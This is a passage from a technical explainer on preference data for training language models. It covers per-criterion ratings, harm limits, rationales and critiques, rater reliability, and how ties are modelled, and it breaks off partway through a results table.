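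Many of the pairs may also involve no safety issue. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, and two answers about vitamin D, for example, may be equally harmless. The safety scorer still has to rank one above the other, and it may do so based on length or a cautious tone. Raters and models often favor detailed answers, so a slight preference for short ones in the safety scorer would be enough to push agreement below 50%. The study's main comparison can't distinguish this from a real willingness to trade safety for helpfulness.

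The result also cannot show that turning ratings into pairs lost safety information, because GPT-4 never rated safety. The dataset's creators had already left it out when they picked the four criteria. To measure what the conversion itself loses, researchers would have to change the weights on those criteria and count how many labels change. Argilla's finding that a different rule changed half of the chosen responses is closer to such a test, although that rule also used a different set of GPT-4 judgments.

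A better test of the safety claim would use only prompts where the more helpful response is also the more dangerous one, and would have people judge both qualities. The labels would then show how much more helpful a response must be to outweigh a given risk.

Training on these labels doesn't seem to make models much less safe, at least on average. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the safety score was 91.8 before training and about 92 after training on either version of UltraFeedback. The score combines a test for hateful text with a test of whether the model refuses unsafe requests without refusing similar harmless ones. It fell to 87.5 when they trained only on prompts from ShareGPT, one of UltraFeedback's sources, and to 58.1 when they trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. However, the starting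 model had already been trained to behave safely, and a model without that training might learn something different from the same pairs. Tunstall and colleagues state that their work on Zephyr aimed at helpfulness and did not consider safety.

### Ratings for each criterion

One alternative is to train a reward model to predict every rating. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets support this with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second version, HelpSteer2, has 10,681 prompts, and Djuhera and colleagues report that more than 1,000 people worked on the ratings. For one response, the loss is the sum of the squared errors:

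loss = sum over criteria of (predicted rating − human rating)²

Training a model to predict ratings is called regression. It avoids the unknown constant in Bradley-Terry scores, because a predicted rating of 2 for correctness means the same thing for every prompt. The predicted ratings can also show that both responses are incorrect.

A developer who wants preference pairs still has to combine the ratings into one score. When Ivison and colleagues made pairs from HelpSteer, they averaged every rating except verbosity, and leaving it out can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, while another scores 3, 2, 4, 1 and 4. Without verbosity, the more correct answer wins 2.75 to 2.5. If the average includes verbosity, the more verbose answer wins 2.8 to 2.4.

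As the earlier table shows, the resulting 9,270 pairs gave almost the same average score as 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons. Ivison and colleagues see this as evidence for rating each criterion separately. It's suggestive, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pairs from HelpSteer2 raised the average score by only 0.35 points. UltraFeedback, which has about six times as many prompts, raised it by 1.3.

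*HelpSteer2-Preference* allows a fairer comparison of ratings and preferences by adding human preferences between responses that already had ratings. Its best method combined regression with Bradley-Terry training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94.1%, the top result at the time, on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. This suggests that ratings and preferences each contain information the other lacks.

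More criteria don't always give better judgments, though. In *UXBench* (2026), language models had to predict whether real users liked or disliked a response. When the models scored responses on several criteria, including HelpSteer2's, they identified only 20% to 42% of the disliked ones. No rating scale or set of criteria beat asking whether the user would like the response. But the users recorded only a like or a dislike, which favors a judgment in the same form. Correctly predicting a dislike also doesn't tell a developer what to fix.

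NVIDIA designed the first HelpSteer dataset for SteerLM, a method that leaves the weighting of criteria until the model is used. The language model trains on responses together with their ratings, and the user can then request ratings such as high correctness and low verbosity. The user has to know what to ask for, and some combinations may be impossible. A request for a very complex answer in very few words is likely to miss one of the two.

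### A limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2023, replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. Raters judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, and mark whether each response is harmful at all. In the researchers' comparison, raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and about 67% on harm, but only 62% when giving a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may therefore come from raters who see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently.

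The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm labels train a second model, C, which gives each response a cost. For two responses, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and each s is 1 if the rater marked that response harmful and −1 if not. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't define a zero point on its own. The other two terms define it by pushing the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

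The language model then trains to maximize the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit, such as zero. In practice it maximizes R − λC, where λ is the weight on harm. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the average of C is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, so nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and raters also found the model more helpful. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with little safety training, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

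The developer still has to choose the limit, and because it applies to the average cost, a model could satisfy it by being very safe most of the time and dangerous occasionally. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. The costs also depend on how raters compare different harms, such as an insult and instructions for making a weapon.

A developer could store Safe RLHF's comparisons in two ordinary preference files, one for helpfulness and one for harm, plus a column for the harmful-or-not labels. The obstacle here is the training objective rather than the file format, because standard DPO has no way to use the harm comparisons as a limit.

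### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight for each criterion doesn't suit an assistant that answers many kinds of questions, because safety should count for more in a question about drug doses than in one about a birthday poem. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to set the weights according to the prompt.

Training has two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter model learns to predict 19 separate ratings, taken from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and other datasets, including one on safety. Next, a small network called a gate learns to read the prompt and assign a weight to each rating. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one:

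score(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + g₂(x) · r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, each r is a predicted rating and each g is its weight. ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from the other ratings, so that long answers don't score well just for being long.

If only helpfulness and safety count, the choice between responses A and B from the earlier example depends on how the gate weights them. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 for a question about gardening, A wins by 4.4 to 3.4. If it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.3 for a question about drug doses, B wins by 4.4 to 2.9. In each case, a developer can see which criterion decided the result.

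ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. ArmoRM also trained on additional data, so its use of separate criteria may not explain the whole improvement.

The gate learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. It infers them from the labels, much like the calculation that put w between 0.6 and 0.67, so the weights reflect how the labelers balanced the criteria. If the labelers rarely preferred a safer but less helpful answer, the gate will give safety little weight. A developer who disagrees can at least see the weights and set different ones without collecting new labels.

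## Reasons and written critiques

Ana and Ben each compare two answers to the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" Answer A is two sentences long and cites a medical study, while answer B is five paragraphs long and cites nothing. Both raters choose A, Ana because it is short and Ben because it cites a source, so they produce identical preference pairs.

The next prompt has a short answer with no source and a long answer with one. Judging by their reasons, Ana will choose the short answer and Ben the long one. A reward model trained on the first pair has no basis for predicting either choice. Suppose it gives an answer a points for being short and b points for citing a source. On the first prompt, A leads by a + b, but on the new one the short answer leads by a − b.

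| a | b | Predicted chance of choosing A on the first prompt | Predicted chance of choosing the short answer on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three versions fit the first pair equally well. As in the earlier medical example, more pairs would help if they varied the two features separately.

Even then, if the file doesn't record who made each choice, training pools Ana's and Ben's choices and gives length and sources equal weight. The model then predicts an even split on the new prompt, which is accurate for the two combined but not for either person.

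### Inferring reasons from choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method to study how much a collection of preference pairs reveals about what its raters liked, without choosing in advance which features to look for.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two responses. A sparse autoencoder (a small neural network) then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair.
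2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
3. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z measures how much more A has of the feature than B does, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. The researchers include length so that a feature doesn't seem to affect the win rate just because it appears in longer answers. They are interested in β, which they convert into a change in win rate.

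The first two steps use only the responses, not the raters' choices, so they show what a model could learn from a dataset. For example, if no pair in a dataset has one response that cites a source and one that doesn't, the ratings can't reveal Ben's reason. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instructions. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content.

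Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the changes in win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
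| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

HH-RLHF's raters marked down clarifying questions, as the Cambridge example suggests people will when they judge only the next reply. A developer who mixes HH-RLHF with LMArena's data also trains on conflicting preferences, because LMArena's voters mark down refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters prefer them when the request is unethical.

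Knowing which feature is responsible makes a problem easier to fix. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena pairs in which a refusal had lost most clearly to an unsafe answer, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original data picked the right response in 8.9% of safety tests, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the reversal it scored 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere. (This overrides what the voters actually wanted, so it's a decision by the developer and not a discovery about the voters.)

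The method can even distinguish Ana from Ben, given enough choices from each. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and its raters differ most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most prefer lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Learning this one preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by only about one point.

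The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. That is impressive for about four readable features per pair, but the results varied widely between datasets. On LMArena the features almost matched the reward model, whereas on HH-RLHF they scored 0.587 against 0.789, so most of what predicts those choices remains unexplained. The method also does not use the prompt and provides little information about correctness.

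The most basic limit is that a feature associated with losing may not be the reason for losing. In Community Alignment, answers that mention sustainability tend to lose, even though three quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought these answers probably lost because they brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant, rather than because raters were hostile to it. A rater could have made this clear by typing "off topic".

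### Putting the reason into the loss

Some preference datasets include annotators' reasons for their choices. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, with up to three reasons for each.

Raters can prefer the same response for very different reasons. In an example on the page describing NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* data, a user wants a JavaScript program that scrambles text by reversing words and inserting letters. Three raters preferred the same program. One wrote that it followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly, and another that it needed improvement but came closer than the alternative. Someone training a model to write correct code would want to know which of these two raters was right.

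NVIDIA's own training code discarded these reasons, much as the popular UltraFeedback pairs left out GPT-4's reasons. The loader in *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) reads only the conversation, the two responses and the overall preference score, and returns a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, gave the DPO loss the term for reasons that it lacks. Their method, RDPO, trains the model to explain each choice as well as to make it:

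loss = DPO loss − γ log π(rationale | x, y⁺ preferred to y⁻)

The new term is small when the model assigns the rationale a high probability, and γ sets its weight. Ana's and Ben's examples now differ, since one trains the model to produce "it's short" and the other "it cites a source". The formula doesn't connect the explanation to the model's later answers. The hope is that learning to explain good answers will help the model write them, because the same weights produce both.

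Adding rationales helped in the experiments. Just and colleagues trained Mistral 7B models on up to 12,000 pairs and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the model before preference training. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO leveled off at a win rate of about 60% after 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%. Its answers averaged 364 characters, compared with 2,021 for DPO, perhaps because many of the rationales included praise for concision. RDPO also scored about one point higher on a trivia test.

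But a language model wrote these rationales, usually the same Mistral model the researchers were about to train. They told it which response had won and asked it to explain why. Its explanations can't recover the difference between Ana's and Ben's reasons, because it receives the same pair twice with nothing to indicate that their reasons differed. The experiment shows that plausible explanations make training more efficient. It doesn't test whether raters' real reasons would add more, which is arguably the more important question.

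Training on wrong rationales made the model much worse. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each was attached to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%. Plain DPO does far better than that against RDPO, so training on wrong rationales seems to be worse than training on none.

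### Writing before scoring

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative one writes a critique before it scores a response, so it can check a calculation or trace through code first. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on HelpSteer3-Preference. They trained the generative model with reinforcement learning, following the DeepSeek-GRM method. This kind of training can use preference labels alone, by reinforcing critiques that lead to the right choice, whether or not they resemble anything a rater wrote.

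The table compares the two when trained on the full dataset. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both test whether a reward model can identify the better response, and the middle columns break down the RM-Bench result.

| Reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Writes a critique first | 73.7% | 91.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
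| Average of 32 critiques | 74.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

A single critique raised accuracy by about nine points in both math and code, but hardly at all in chat and safety. Writing a critique seems to help when there is something to work out, but it is much less useful for knowing what people like, which is what preference data is supposed to supply.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two reward models started from different language models. The critique method failed when it started from the Bradley-Terry version's language model, and needed one that already reasoned before answering. It also takes more than 100 times as much computation per judgment, and Wang and colleagues consider it much less practical for RLHF, where training requires a huge number of scores.

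A critique can also go to a model that revises the answer. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues worked with more than 7,000 people. Some wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response, and others then edited 14,461 of the responses to follow it. The researchers trained one model to write feedback and another to make the edits, using these human examples.

To measure what the feedback contributes, they also trained an editing model that receives none. The table shows the results when each version edits answers from a strong 70-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 has mostly easy prompts and Arena-Hard has difficult ones.

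| System | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with feedback | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edited with feedback, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The feedback made the edits worse on easy prompts. On hard ones it turned a slight loss into a gain, although the 1.9-point gap is not much larger than the margin of error of about 1.5 on each score. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that a simple answer needs only general polish, while a difficult one needs someone to point out the problem.

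Human editors leave most of a response unchanged, so a model trained to imitate them could get a low loss by copying the original. It did this about 30% of the time, regardless of the feedback. Wang and colleagues fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to an unchanged response or an edit that ignored the feedback. These were ordinary Bradley-Terry pairs, but the feedback was included in the prompt because the format has no separate field for it.

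### Learning directly from feedback

Editing improves a single answer without changing the model that wrote it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses feedback to change the model itself. Its method, SDPO, relies on a language model's ability to often recognize its mistake once someone has pointed it out.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with

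return list(range(1, n + 1))

and gets the feedback "Don't include n." SDPO doesn't ask for a new answer. It puts the feedback into the prompt and has the same model calculate how probable each token of its old answer now looks. The credit for token t is

Aₜ = log[π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the request, y is the answer and f is the feedback. Most tokens look as probable as before, so their credit is near zero. The "+ 1" does not. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its credit would be log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, and training would make it less likely next time, when there is no feedback to read. (The full method does this for the possible alternatives to each token as well.) GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same credit.

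On programming problems with error messages as feedback, SDPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. It also did better on average in science and tool use, though GRPO stayed ahead in biology. Those tasks had no written feedback, so SDPO showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead. Some of the advantage therefore comes from giving each token its own credit, which doesn't require written feedback.

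Several methods vary this idea. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second answer after reading a critique, then trains it to match that quality on the first try. *MulFeRL* (2026) takes critiques from GPT-4o and, somewhat like RDPO, includes a term for predicting the critique's words. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO never trains the model in its role as teacher. The model can therefore learn only from feedback it can already interpret, and "division by zero" is easier to interpret than "a bit cold".

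Applying SDPO to human comments would take some work, because it needs feedback on answers the model has just written, while the comments in HelpSteer3 are about responses that other models wrote in 2024. A feedback model trained on human comments, like HelpSteer3's, could in principle comment on new answers, but SDPO has no way to check the feedback, so any mistakes would go straight into training. In the Python example, the feedback arguably teaches the model to get an ordinary request wrong, since "from 1 to n" normally includes n.

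### Do raters know why they chose?

All of this assumes that annotators' reasons are worth having. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that assumption using a psychology technique called choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and had to justify some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

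One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. The justification page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% makes stated reasons look worse than they are, as a breakdown of the 200 explanations shows.

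| What the explanation was about | Share |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response on the screen, which the person had rejected | 21% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

People clearly invented a reason in about a fifth of cases. More often they explained their real choice without noticing that they were shown a different text. The design also made swaps easy to miss, because the page showed only one response, with no letter to identify it. Professional tools often keep both responses in view. Language models did most of the sorting into categories, with manual checks.

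Still, a fifth is a lot, and people's explanations for swapped choices were no shorter or slower than their genuine ones, so a developer couldn't filter them out by length or speed. Nobody swaps responses in ordinary data collection, but people can make up reasons without being tricked. Wu recalls a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

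Some evidence, however, suggests that written explanations are related to the responses being compared. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with the features their method had found in the same pairs. At least one of each pair's four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, against 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the rest. The high random rate means the matching was loose, but explanations unrelated to the responses would not have produced the gap.

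Having a model write the reasons doesn't avoid the problem. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Most objected, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in their context. When that reasoning was removed, DeepSeek-R1 went along with the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. To produce rationales for RDPO, a model is similarly told which response won and asked to explain why, so it will probably give a plausible reason for a mistaken label too.

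A bare click can be just as arbitrary as an invented reason, and it's harder to catch because it contains nothing to check, so developers shouldn't ignore reasons and trust the clicks. A person who doesn't notice that their choice has changed may have had only a weak preference, or may just have forgotten. Wu didn't ask anyone to repeat a comparison, so we can't tell from the study how many clicks would have come out differently on another day. But the participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

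Standard tests of reward models are also bad at revealing unreliable clicks. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected scores for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one. Yet the small model's accuracy fell by less than a point when 10% were reversed, and by only 4.5 points when 30% were. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If 90% of raters prefer A, reversing 16% of the labels leaves 77% for A, and the score difference falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct. The damage was far greater when Wu reversed the closest 30% of pairs, where real raters are also likely to be least sure.

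Unlike a click, a stated reason implies a prediction that can be tested. If Ben says he chose an answer for its source, a developer can delete the source and ask him to compare the answers again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach to reward models. It asks a language model for possible explanations of a preference, including shortcuts such as unnecessary length, and each explanation must describe something that a small edit could add or remove. With human raters, each test would also produce a new preference pair that differs in only one respect. Those are the pairs that separate a from b, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training can use them without changing the file format or the loss.

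## Ties, "neither" and "cannot judge"

Sometimes a rater has no preference. A preference pair needs a winner, so either the rater picks one anyway or the comparison is dropped from the data. In both cases, the data does not record at least five different judgments.

| Judgment | Example | What training could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Two correct, clear answers to a sum | Encourage both |
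| Equally bad | Two answers that give the wrong drug dose | Discourage both |
| Too close to call | Two summaries, one perhaps slightly better | Keep their scores close together |
| Not competent to judge | Two proofs in a field the rater never studied | Nothing, until another rater looks |
| Not comparable | One reply to a grieving user is accurate but brusque, another kind but vague | Score accuracy and kindness separately |

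A single "tie" button would merge most of these. KTO takes a label for each response, so it could learn from the top two rows, but only if the file records which of the two the rater meant.

### Raters who abstain and models that decline

Rater abstention is easy to confuse with a model declining to answer. In a sample pair from NVIDIA, the prompt is "What is 2+2?", the chosen response is "The answer is 4." and the rejected one is "I don't know." The rater confidently rejected the response that declined to answer, whereas an abstention would have produced no pair.

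A preference pair can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. For every question they made six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage among nine distractors, and the other three contained only distractors. Four language models answered from the passages alone, producing 2,400 responses.

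Another language model labeled each response as an attempt, an abstention or unusable. It also checked whether each attempt was correct, complete and faithful to the passages. When the supporting passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and these checks decided between two attempts. When it was missing, an abstention beat any attempt, and the checks were ignored. The same abstention can therefore be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, depending on whether the supporting passage was present.

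After DPO on a general collection of such pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model improved most at preferring a refusal when the evidence was missing. On the legal test, the best mix of training data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. Franzone and colleagues had to balance the lengths of the responses, probably because refusals are short and a model can otherwise learn to judge by length.

Four responses give six comparisons, so the study had 3,600. After discarding ties, Franzone and colleagues had 1,220 pairs, about a third. When the supporting passage is missing, the result is six ties whether all four models rightly abstain or all four invent an answer. Discarding ties therefore removes both a complete success and a complete failure from the data. The labels on the individual responses distinguish the two cases, so a developer who keeps those labels could still train on them with KTO.

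The judges also seem to have disagreed more about whether there was a winner than about which response won. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. Most of the remaining 7% presumably became ties.

### What training does with a tie

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B. Ten prefer A, five prefer B and 85 call it a tie. If a developer drops the ties, A wins two thirds of the remaining votes, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by log 2, or about 0.69. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A leads by 52.5 to 47.5 and the gap in scores is 0.10. Dropping ties can therefore produce a clear preference for one response when most raters had none.

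Counting a tie as half a win means giving it a label of 0.5, as Christiano's team did. With d as the difference r(A) − r(B), the loss becomes

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss has a slope of σ(d) − ½, where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is zero, so the pair doesn't change them. If A is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.81 and the slope is 0.23, so training moves the scores closer together. At a gap of 4, the slope is 0.48, close to its limit of one half.

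A developer can represent a tie without adding a new field by writing the pair twice, once with A as the chosen response and once with B. The two ordinary losses add up to twice the tie loss, so any tool that trains on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry or DPO loss can also train on ties.

In DPO, a tie label trains the model to keep the odds between A and B the same as they were before training, because the scores are measured against the reference model. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write A as B, the label trains the model to preserve that ratio. In setups with no reference model, a 0.5 label instead pushes the two toward equal probability. The tie label also has no effect on whether both responses become more or less probable, so training treats two excellent answers and two terrible ones alike.

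### The zeros in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's 2025 loader for HelpSteer3, the human preference dataset from the previous section, handles ties in a third way. When an example's overall preference is zero, it uses response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response and discards response 2. It logs a warning about once per thousand such examples.

The score difference is then r(A) − r(A), which is zero whatever the model's weights are. The loss stays at 0.69, the gradient is zero, and the example uses computing time without teaching the model anything. NVIDIA's DPO code also has an optional supervised fine-tuning loss, and such losses normally train the model to imitate the chosen response. With that loss on, the example could do harm by teaching the model to copy response 1 just because it came first. An earlier NVIDIA guide used this function as its example of how to format DPO data.

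Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, left out the zeros when they trained reward models. These zeros record disagreement rather than ties. Raters chose from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for "equal". The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, dropped the example if those differed by more than 2, then averaged the labels and rounded the result. Under these rules, an example gets a zero only when two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

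The real ties are among the slight preferences, because the instructions told raters who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. If all three raters saw a tie, the file would contain a unanimous slight preference for the shorter response. This could have taught reward models to favor short answers, but any such effect was too weak to matter much in English. The English reward model picked the right response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was verbose.

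Raters could also choose "Neither response is valid", which the instructions reserved for cases where both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. One such vote removed the whole example, even if the other raters had a clear preference. If each rater has a 5% chance of choosing this option on a prompt, three raters will remove it 14% of the time and five raters 23% of the time. The rule keeps arbitrary winners out of the data, but it also removes the prompts the models handled worst.

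Wang and colleagues relied mostly on recruitment to ensure that raters were competent. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. They could flag and skip a task that needed coding or a language outside their assignment. The list of flags had no general option for "I can't judge this", so a biologist who received a hard physics question was expected to search the web and choose.

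How often raters hedge may also depend on which vendor employs them. Preferences in the English and code data cluster around "better", while those in the multilingual data, which came from a different vendor, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

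### A model with three outcomes

Instead of forcing ties into a model with two outcomes, a developer can use one that predicts them. The statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published such a model in 1967. Give each response a strength, p(A) = exp(r(A)), and choose a threshold θ of at least 1. Then

P(A wins) = p(A) / [p(A) + θ p(B)]

P(B wins) = p(B) / [p(B) + θ p(A)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) p(A) p(B) / { [p(A) + θ p(B)] · [p(B) + θ p(A)] }

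If both strengths are 1 and θ is 2, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and so does B. The chance of a tie is (4 − 1)/(3 × 3), also one third. Setting θ to 1 makes ties impossible and reduces the model to Bradley-Terry.

The idea is that a rater perceives the gap between two responses with some error, and names a winner only if the perceived gap is bigger than log θ. With θ = 2, ties become rarer as the true gap grows:

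| A's score minus B's | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The chance that A wins can also be written as σ(r(A) − r(B) − log θ). Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 uses the same expression, with log θ as the margin. A rater who picks a winner despite having a tie button gives evidence of a larger gap, so training pushes the scores further apart. After a tie, training pulls the scores together with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted chances of A and B winning.

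The model gives yet another answer for the 100 raters. To reproduce their 10 wins, 85 ties and 5 losses, θ has to be about 13, and A leads by 0.37. Davidson's 1970 alternative keeps the odds of a win against a loss at p(A) to p(B), so for this single comparison it gives the same lead as dropping the ties.

| Treatment of the 85 ties | A's estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.69 |
| Davidson model | 0.69 |
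| Rao-Kupper model | 0.37 |
| Count each as half a win | 0.10 |

Which estimate is right depends on what the raters meant, and the data don't show that. If most of them were in a hurry, the 15 who chose are the best guide. If they looked carefully and saw no difference, 0.10 is closer to the truth. All of the models would treat a tie as evidence about the responses, even when the rater pressed "tie" because they didn't know enough to judge.

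Both models also work with DPO. They depend only on the difference between two scores, so the constant Z(x) cancels as before, and a developer can put DPO's implicit scores into the formulas. With d as the difference between those scores, the loss for a tie under Rao-Kupper is

loss = −log[1 − σ(d − log θ) − σ(−d − log θ)]

The obstacle here is in the schema and the loader, which have to carry a third label, more than in the mathematics.

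### Do tied examples improve training?

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that two other works from that year had trained reward models with these three-outcome formulas. It proposes something simpler, which needs no threshold. Each comparison gets a label z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.7 for "slightly better", and the usual loss splits accordingly:

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

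With z = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a binary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if the rater's preference was slight.

The method assumes that labels are right on average across raters, which the paper calls "wisdom of the crowd". Under this assumption, the paper proves that finer labels lower the reward model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a type of model can fit random noise. Ties show why this is plausible. If raters must choose between two equally good responses, they effectively pick at random, and each label is 0 or 1. A label of 0.5 has the same average without the noise.

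*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* reports experiments in which mixing some tied examples into the training data improved reward models, and presents this as a result worth exploring further. The proportion of ties matters, because a dataset made entirely of ties would teach a reward model to give everything the same score.

A test outside language modeling found much less. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment such as a maze. A program that knew the true outcome compared two predictions and declared a tie when both were equally far off. The table shows the final prediction error after 10,000 labels (lower is better). "Uniform" means the comparisons started from states chosen evenly, while RENEW concentrated on states where the model was uncertain.

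| Environment | Choice of comparisons | Ties left out | Ties labeled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Uniform | 0.023 | 0.021 |
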